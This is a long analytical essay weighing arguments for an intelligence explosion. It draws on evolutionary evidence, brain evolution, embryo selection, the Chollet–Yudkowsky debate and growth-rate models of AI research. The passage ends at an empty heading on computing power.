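Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that something heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. Chalmers put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The first premise alone refutes the principle that nothing can produce something more intelligent than itself, because one exception disproves a universal rule, even one that took a long time. Someone who believes that God guided evolution can deny that evolution is an exception, which is why Chalmers specified that it worked without miracles.

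The one-step claim needs more support than this, because it is about what people or machines can make. Human engineers might be worse than evolution at producing minds, and Kelly's comparison with chimpanzees was meant to raise that doubt. Evolution on Earth has also produced no mind more intelligent than a human one. Chalmers needed his second premise to infer from evolution's success that engineers could succeed too, and that premise is much more plausible if intelligence was fairly easy to evolve.

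Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that human existence is a poor guide to how easily evolution produces intelligence. They imagined two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems can improve gradually until they reach the human level, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the other, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces an intelligent species. Either way, every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

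Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence here. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of them wakes up and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Observers exist in either case, so heads and tails are equally likely. If she then learns that she is in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low room number after heads but only one person in 100 has one after tails.

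The self-indication assumption adds that existing is evidence that many observers exist. So before she sees her room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once she learns that she is in room 7, the two are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because easy evolution would create vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that this effect would outweigh evidence favouring extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one. They recognised that many people would object to such a confident conclusion about biology based on almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, however, the fact that humans exist does not settle the question, and the details of evolutionary history matter.

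### Clever animals and hard steps

Knowing whether an ability evolved more than once is useful. Humans could not ask this question unless their ancestors had acquired every ability that human intelligence requires, but unrelated animals did not have to acquire the same abilities.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also clever. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Evolution therefore seems able to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

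Slides that Shulman prepared for MIRI list three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. Or the worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence for a hard final step, because the first species to get there may drive its rivals to extinction.

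The dates of hard steps in evolution may tell us little about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a person with one hour to open several combination locks by trial and error. Suppose one lock takes ten hours on average, another takes a million years, and we hear only about people who open them all in time. In those successful attempts, both locks will take about the same time on average, because only very lucky attempts fit into the hour. Hard steps in evolution would likewise appear spread out across the history of a successful planet, even if some were much harder than others.

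The dates do say something about how many there were. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose intelligence requires *n* such steps, one after another, and a planet stays habitable for *T* years. Among the planets that succeed, the share that do so by time *t* is approximately:

(t/T)ⁿ

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce human intelligence, and may have had about 5.6 billion before the Sun made it uninhabitable. If evolving intelligence required one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets that produced it would do so as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps, about a fifth would, and with 20, only about 1 per cent. Dozens of hard steps are therefore unlikely, unless Earth's habitable period is much shorter than 5.6 billion years.

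Shulman and Bostrom also inferred that at most one hard step took place in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just finished, the other six could have fallen anywhere in 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million is less than 1 per cent. One hard step would still be enough to make human intelligence extremely rare, so this evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

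### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution succeeds on most planets, it uses a huge number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cited a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. They then asked how much computing power engineers would need to repeat the relevant part of the process.

One estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems starts with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects and allows each a generous 100,000 neurons. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, raised to 10²⁵ to include other animals. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per simulated second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, which would take about 10³⁷ calculations a second. The full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulation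 is. The fastest computer in 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸, but reaching 10³⁷ would still take a machine about ten billion billion times faster.

Engineers would not have to copy all of evolution. A great deal of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations, and intelligence brings little benefit to an animal that will probably die before it can use what it learns. An engineer could also test a candidate in much less than a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom thought these shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and saw no good way to choose between these figures.

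The usual method of training neural networks is one shortcut, because it does not have to wait for lucky mutations as evolution does. The history of life does not show how many others there are. Evolution is good evidence that unintelligent processes can produce intelligence, but it does not show how long engineers would take to do the same.

### Is a designer much better than evolution?

Chalmers assumed that foresight gives engineers a large advantage. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It accepts that designers can plan, run experiments and leap over gaps that evolution must cross in small steps. But it argues that designers and evolution both depend on luck to find something really new, and that a dramatic increase in intelligence would require such a discovery.

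The essay uses Moravec's example of flight against him. Aircraft are still less manoeuvrable than birds and insects and use energy less efficiently, so a century of engineering has not clearly beaten evolution. One reader replied that comparing a Boeing 747 with an eagle is unfair, because small things are stronger for their weight than large ones. Aircraft also fly much faster than any bird and carry hundreds of people across oceans. Which flies better depends on the task, and comparisons of intelligence have the same problem.

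The essay's other example was that no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero has since done so, although chess has a much clearer test of success than the design of minds does.

### How the human brain grew

Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, but fossils rarely preserve a better one. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, puts the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, at about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's. Brain volume rose over the last 3 million years to between about 1,350 and 1,500 cubic centimetres in modern humans and Neanderthals. *Messing with the mind* (2014) emphasises that part of this rise accompanied an increase in body size.

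The growth was uneven. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined data from 14 studies and found four phases:

| Years before present | Average brain volume |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Fairly stable |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Rising |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Fairly stable |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Rising |

Gingerich also estimated that average volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same rate that biologists observe in living animals. If a standard deviation is 100 cubic centimetres, that is 15 cubic centimetres per generation. Sixty such steps in the same direction would add 900 cubic centimetres in less than 2,000 years. The actual increase took about 3 million years, so most of the steps must have cancelled out. A population could not keep up the faster pace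 for long, because it would run short of useful genetic variation. Still, human evolution seems to have been slow partly because selection was weak and changing, and not only because a larger brain is difficult to build.

Researchers disagree about how hominin brain size increased. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) concludes that brains grew mainly within each species, and that growth sped up in more recent lineages. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that long periods without change are hard to reconcile with steady growth within species. On either account, selection acted on populations over thousands of generations, and no individual planned the result.

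An adult human's brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. The size of the holes where arteries passed through fossil skulls gives some idea of how the brain's energy use changed. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster than brain volume during human evolution*, a 2016 paper, estimated that blood flow rose in proportion to brain volume raised to the power of 1.41. By that formula, a brain three times as large received about 4.7 times as much blood, or over 50 per cent more for each cubic centimetre. Our ancestors had to find enough extra food to make a larger brain worthwhile. A machine can use far more power than a human body can supply, as long as someone will pay for it.

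Brain size was not the only thing that mattered. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres but made sophisticated tools. Brain size has also fallen since its peak. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for late Palaeolithic people, towards the end of the last ice age, while *Messing with the mind* gives 1,350 for people today. The samples differ and bodies have changed too, so the apparent 10 per cent fall is approximate.

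The clearest change in the skull over the past 100,000 years is in its shape. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* already had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, but that the rounder modern form appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Genes that affect the brain may have changed without leaving a trace on skulls. But there is no sign of biological growth on anything like the scale of what people have achieved in the same period.

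### What culture and schooling changed

Most of that achievement came from cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from earlier ones and adds to what it learned. A child born 30,000 years ago and adopted into a modern family could probably have learned to read and perhaps to program. A modern child raised by Palaeolithic hunters would have learned to make stone tools and track animals, but not algebra.

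Schooling affects even the scores psychologists use to measure intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined many studies in 2018 and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. Average scores in many countries also rose by roughly 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Researchers dispute how much of this was a gain in general intelligence and how much was familiarity with the kind of thinking the tests reward.

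The sceptics are right that people have not redesigned their inherited brains, but people's abilities have still grown. A person with mathematics, writing and a computer can solve problems that nobody with the same brain could have solved 50,000 years ago. Culture made this possible much faster than genes could have, so the slow pace of biological evolution is a poor guide to how quickly other methods could improve a problem-solver.

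Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 in *Surprised by Brains*, part of a debate about rapid AI progress that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book. It is an imaginary dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of life and have just noticed the first humans. The Skeptic argues that because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything complicated, brains might at best work 50 per cent faster than natural selection. Even the Believer is far too cautious, predicting that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years.

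The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the human genome, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The mistake is to assume that ability rises in proportion to shared genes.

When a reader complained that the dialogue was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed. He wanted to show how unlikely human intelligence would have seemed in advance, so that people would not dismiss a prediction just because it sounded ridiculous. Another reader said this makes radical change seem possible but not probable. A third pointed out that chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains, whereas people can copy one another's inventions. If AI developers or their machines can copy improvements too, the leader may not get as far ahead of the others as humans got ahead of chimpanzees.

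### Choosing embryos

People may soon be able to alter human intelligence biologically. Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* predicted that human intelligence would be advancing rapidly by 2050, alongside machine intelligence. It cited cheap genome sequencing and the ability to read an embryo's DNA from a single cell. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence.

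The possible gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts those differences. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made an early theoretical estimate in a separate 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that genetic differences among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, and that a test could measure them perfectly. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing one embryo from ten would add about 11.5 points. Choosing from two would add about 4 points, and from 100 about 19. Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain because it is less likely to beat the best one so far.

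Real genetic scores are much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that, with the scores then available, the chosen embryo would be only about 2.5 points above the average of its siblings. Scores have improved since. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect Genomics claimed an average gain of more than 6 points from ten embryos, but the company was selling the service. No group of selected children is old enough to test these predictions, and scores are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies.

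Embryo selection makes reproduction slightly more like what Chalmers called an extendible method. But even a gain of 11 IQ points would take about 25 years to reach the next parents, so four rounds would take a century. Shulman and Bostrom discussed a speculative way to speed this up, in which technicians would grow eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and run several generations of selection in a laboratory. They estimated that five such generations would add less than 65 points. Nobody can yet do this safely with human cells, and the resulting children would still need about two decades to grow up.

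### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

Chollet's essay treats intelligence as situated, meaning it depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he cites children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak. In his view, improving the brain alone cannot increase intelligence without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself increase a factory's output.

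Yudkowsky, in a reply published by MIRI, accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denies that it must need a lot. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. People can already drive cars and fly aircraft, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop in children who grow up alone, because human children have nearly always had company. An engineer might still manage to build such a brain, just as engineers use wheels and steel even though evolution never produced wheels for limbs or bones of steel.

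This answers the claim that situated intelligence must improve slowly, but it does not show that the necessary experience will be quick to get. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself superhuman Go in three days because it could play games as fast as its computers allowed. A ten-year drug trial cannot be sped up in this way.

Chollet next observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve all its outstanding problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky's main reply was that even these people had brains much like everyone else's. Suppose a complicated new ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten, so natural selection can do little to favour the combination. Members of a sexually reproducing species therefore share nearly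 all their complex mental machinery and differ in smaller ways. On this argument, the most intelligent human does not mark the limit of intelligence, just as the most intelligent chimpanzee does not.

Yudkowsky drew further support from the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, but humans have walked on the Moon. He concluded that fairly small changes to a brain can have enormous practical effects.

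That comparison is strong evidence that ape-like intelligence was not near a natural limit, but weaker evidence that the next improvement will be easy to find. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that harmful mutations may explain why some people are less intelligent than others, much as removing one gear can ruin a clock, but that a similarly small change would not necessarily improve a mind that already works well.

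Culture also complicates the comparison, because no human could have reached the Moon without thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. The crucial biological change may have been a modest improvement in the ability to learn from others, which let knowledge build up. If so, much of the difference came from a single transition that later minds cannot repeat, since they already have the knowledge. Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees living among people do not become engineers, so the biological change was still essential. Both points can be true, in which case we cannot infer from the Moon landing how much a better brain would achieve by itself.

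Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that one machine cannot outdo the combined efforts of many people. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from strong players. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human Go knowledge. Groups of people are often inefficient because speech and writing are slow ways to communicate. These examples refute the general assumption, but both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so they do not show that one machine could outdo everyone else at designing AI. AlphaGo Zero itself was built by a team of researchers with many computers.

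Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, because the improvement takes place in shared tools. Yudkowsky found this startling and asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but had only ordinary access to computers. He guessed that progress might still be 50 times as fast, even though waiting for experiments would hold them back. Even if his guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference.

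The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that intelligence alone does not explain why some people change history, and he expected future progress to come more from better tools than from simulated geniuses. But he rejected Chollet's claim that science advances at a roughly constant pace. He thought progress speeds up, because physics helps people build better computers, and computer simulations then help physicists.

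Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had not sped up in recent decades, but blamed human institutions and biology. Every new scientist has to spend years learning what earlier scientists knew, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another.

Developers can copy a program in minutes, change it, test the new version, and go back to the old one if the change makes it worse. Surgeons cannot do this with a brain, and geneticists have to wait for a child to grow up to see the effect of a change. People's failure to redesign their own brains is therefore weak evidence that machines could not redesign software, although a machine that can edit a program may still be unable to improve it.

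## From one better successor to many

Suppose people build a machine somewhat better than they are at designing machines. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much better a machine it could design, how much that successor could add, and how long each round would take.

### Proportionate gains

The step from one better successor to many relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine can then build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133. At this rate, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over the generations required.

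The thesis implies a series of increasingly intelligent machines only if people can first build one more intelligent than themselves. If the best machine that people could build scored only 90, that machine could build one that scored at most 81, and the next would score at most 73.

Chalmers's main evidence was Alan Turing. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems fairly small, he argued, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains would continue over many generations. He also objected that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing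 computers, and it is not obvious that his computers could design anything.

Both objections are sound. Chalmers can avoid the confusion by restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone, as he did with programming skill. But he would then need evidence that better designers produce proportionately better designers. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he wrote that the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

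In his reply, Chalmers also describes a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he thinks the limits of the human brain might bring diminishing returns. Machine design may not have the same limits, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form can't establish the conclusion without evidence about the particular skill.

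Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the commentators, objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit, as in Chalmers's own example of gains that halve each time. If the gains are counted in points rather than percentages, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never take a score of 100 past 120. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That definition rules out such a limit, but the proportionality thesis then has to guarantee the fixed amount.

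Shrinking gains do not always lead to a limit. If the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, each equal to 10 divided by the generation number, the total eventually passes any number you choose. But it grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 generations to get from 100 to 200. Sceptics therefore need to show how quickly the gains shrink, and believers in an explosion need to show that they shrink slowly or not at all.

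### Fermi's pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more thinking to invest in the next round. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He began with a simpler process, the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Their reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, and the rest escape or are absorbed without splitting one. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called the multiplication factor. If it is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

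Yudkowsky gives the pile's multiplication factor as 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. That makes 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

Most neutrons completed the cycle much faster than that. But about 0.6 per cent were delayed, because they were released later, when fragments of the split atoms broke down. Without them, the factor would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, which made it slow enough to control.

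Yudkowsky adds that if the factor had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. This seems too fast, because each generation would have to take less than a tenth of a millisecond, and a generation in a graphite reactor typically takes about a millisecond. At that rate, the number would double in just over a second, which is still about a hundred times faster than in the real pile with the same multiplication factor.

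Yudkowsky used the pile to distinguish three possibilities for AI. In what he called a fizzle, the returns are too small to sustain the process. Suppose an AI gets back only the logarithm of the work it invests, so that 1,000 units return 3. If it adds those 3 units to its investment, it gets back 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In a combustion, returns are just large enough to keep growth going, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an explosion, an AI quickly reinvests large gains in its own software, or in computers that already exist, without waiting for new factories.

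He did not intend the pile as an argument that AI will behave the same way. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI. An AI might also look for a way round an obstacle, which uranium cannot do with a control rod. And because each new neutron is like the last, the multiplication factor stays the same unless someone changes the pile. In a chain of successors, each machine differs from its maker, and the returns may rise or fall as the machines improve.

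### The growth equation

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that lets the rate of improvement depend on how capable the system already is:

rate of increase of A = k × Aʳ

A is a measure of an AI system's capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r describes the returns. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Its percentage growth stays the same, so A grows exponentially. If r is between 0 and 1, A rises by more each year, but its percentage growth falls. If r is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

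The following table shows four systems that start with A at 1 and initially improve at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Returns | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| r = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| r = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |

The last system reaches infinity after ten years. Yet after one year it is only about 1 per cent ahead of the slowest, a difference that a rough measurement of AI capability would easily miss.

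Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve all the way. The equation may describe a period of rapid growth well and then stop applying. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion must therefore argue that r is above 1 now and will stay there while capability increases many times over.

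### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The value of r depends on how research works. Several recent models of AI progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers repeating one another's work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers add the same amount to A each year, so the percentage growth in A falls as A rises.

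If people do the research, better technology does not automatically create more researchers. But if AI systems do it, better software can. A 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which Ord discusses, lets A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If a program needs only half as much computing power as before, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. The amount of research labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

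rate of increase of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the computing power stays the same, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra artificial researchers speed up progress by more than the increasing difficulty slows it down. If λ is 0.5, for example, r is 1.1 when β is 0.4 and 0.9 when β is 0.6.

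Thorstad stresses that ideas often get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they won approval for fewer than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish get caught first. Sending a better angler does not make the remaining fish less wary, and he expects machines to face the same problem as human researchers.

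He is probably right about that, but harder ideas alone do not make r less than 1. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the pace. That is just over 4 doublings of research, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research.

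In Jones's equation, this would make β about a fifth of λ. If λ were 0.5, β would be 0.1 and r would be 1.4. So if artificial researchers had done all this work, and had become more numerous or faster in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were becoming harder to find. This shows that research can become much less productive while r remains above 1. It is not a forecast for chips, which also need factories and money, and Thorstad points out that transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

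### The time each generation takes

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. A real AI system usually has to be complete before it can help design its successor. Ord therefore rewrote the equation with separate generations and got a very different result.

One of his examples has r equal to 2. In the continuous version, if A starts at 1 and k is 1, A equals 1/(1 − t) after t years. It reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after a year. Now suppose that each system takes a year to build and contributes nothing until it is finished. Every year, A becomes A + A²:

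1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806

When the continuous curve reaches infinity, the system built in yearly steps has only reached 2. After that it grows extremely fast, and the number after 1,806 is more than three million. But every number in the series is finite, and with a fixed generation time, only a finite number of generations can be complete by any given date. A can therefore never reach infinity in finite time, however large r is.

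The two versions differ because shorter steps let the gains compound more often. With six-month steps, A reaches about 2.6 by the end of the first year, and with three-month steps it reaches about 3.7. The continuous version in effect has infinitely many steps in a year.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a chain whose generations do get shorter. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems then take over the work. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the artificial engineers, and they complete the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months. The total time for an endless series of doublings is:

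2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The last part of this schedule is hard to believe. After 20 doublings, only about two minutes of the four years remain. The engineers have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of computers, then 30 seconds for the one after that.

Ord proved that, in any such chain, A reaches infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit over the generations. If the times halve, as in Solomonoff's model, a gain of one point per generation is enough. But if they shrink from 1 year to ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total is infinite, and there is no singularity however large the gains are.

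Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless slower research provides a new model.

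Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month. The generations then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Computers become 32 times as fast in a little under four years. After that, their speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 each year. Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI as a whole. Growth would speed up as machines took over the research, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

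This is a serious objection to models with a singularity. Thorstad describes one by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An infinite number of generations would have to fit into the last three days. But the objection does little to weaken the acceleration claim, which requires only that growth speeds up for some time, as it does in a series that goes from 1 to 1,806 in four generations. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous without any singularity.

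### What is growing

In the model with r = 1 + λ − β, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, a company can run a thousand copies of an artificial researcher instead of one, but each copy is no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower limit, because the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

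More labour can achieve a great deal by itself. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. He thought this being would be far beyond humans even if it used no better methods of reasoning. But some problems may need an idea that no number of copies of the same researcher would have. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at work that cannot be scored automatically.

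Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each decade.

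This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites research that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For chess and Go, that conclusion depends on measuring skill by ratings rather than by the odds of winning. The same research found a similar pattern in weather prediction and protein folding, but there we also have to decide what counts as twice as good.

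The choice of scale also changes r. If A grows exponentially, r is 1 for A but 0 for the logarithm of A, which grows linearly. A value of r therefore means little unless we know what A measures. Efficiency has the advantage of a definite scale, because doubling it means that the same computers can do twice as much of the same work.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity cannot remove the singularity, because the logarithm also goes to infinity, but other changes of measure can. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 1 task out of 100, then 1 in 1,000, then none at all. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate only rises from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete. An infinite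 time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in METR's test, but the system might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

### Estimates of r

Ord's paper gives no estimate of r. Researchers who do give estimates often use the letter r for a different number, λ divided by β, which is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is, but the two values can differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.25.

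Davidson and Houlden, who take rapid acceleration seriously, used a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio in a 2025 study, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

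Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in 2024. For Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually detailed records, they found about 0.8. If that figure applied to AI research, the acceleration would fade. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, but all were very uncertain. A central estimate of 1.2 is weak evidence for an explosion, because the plausible range includes both a chain that slows down and one that speeds up sharply.

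Some of the disagreement is about how much growth would count as a singularity. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that defends the singularity hypothesis against philosophical critics, defines a singularity as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad's definition requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Three years of progress in one year might satisfy the first definition but fall far short of Thorstad's.

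Better estimates of today's returns would not settle what happens in the long run. Whether A reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, and weak returns can come before or after strong ones. Ord treats returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it. Even a rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is coming. If A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continues, it will be about 310 times as large after a year, but it will never reach infinity on any finite date.

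### Computing power as a bottleneck

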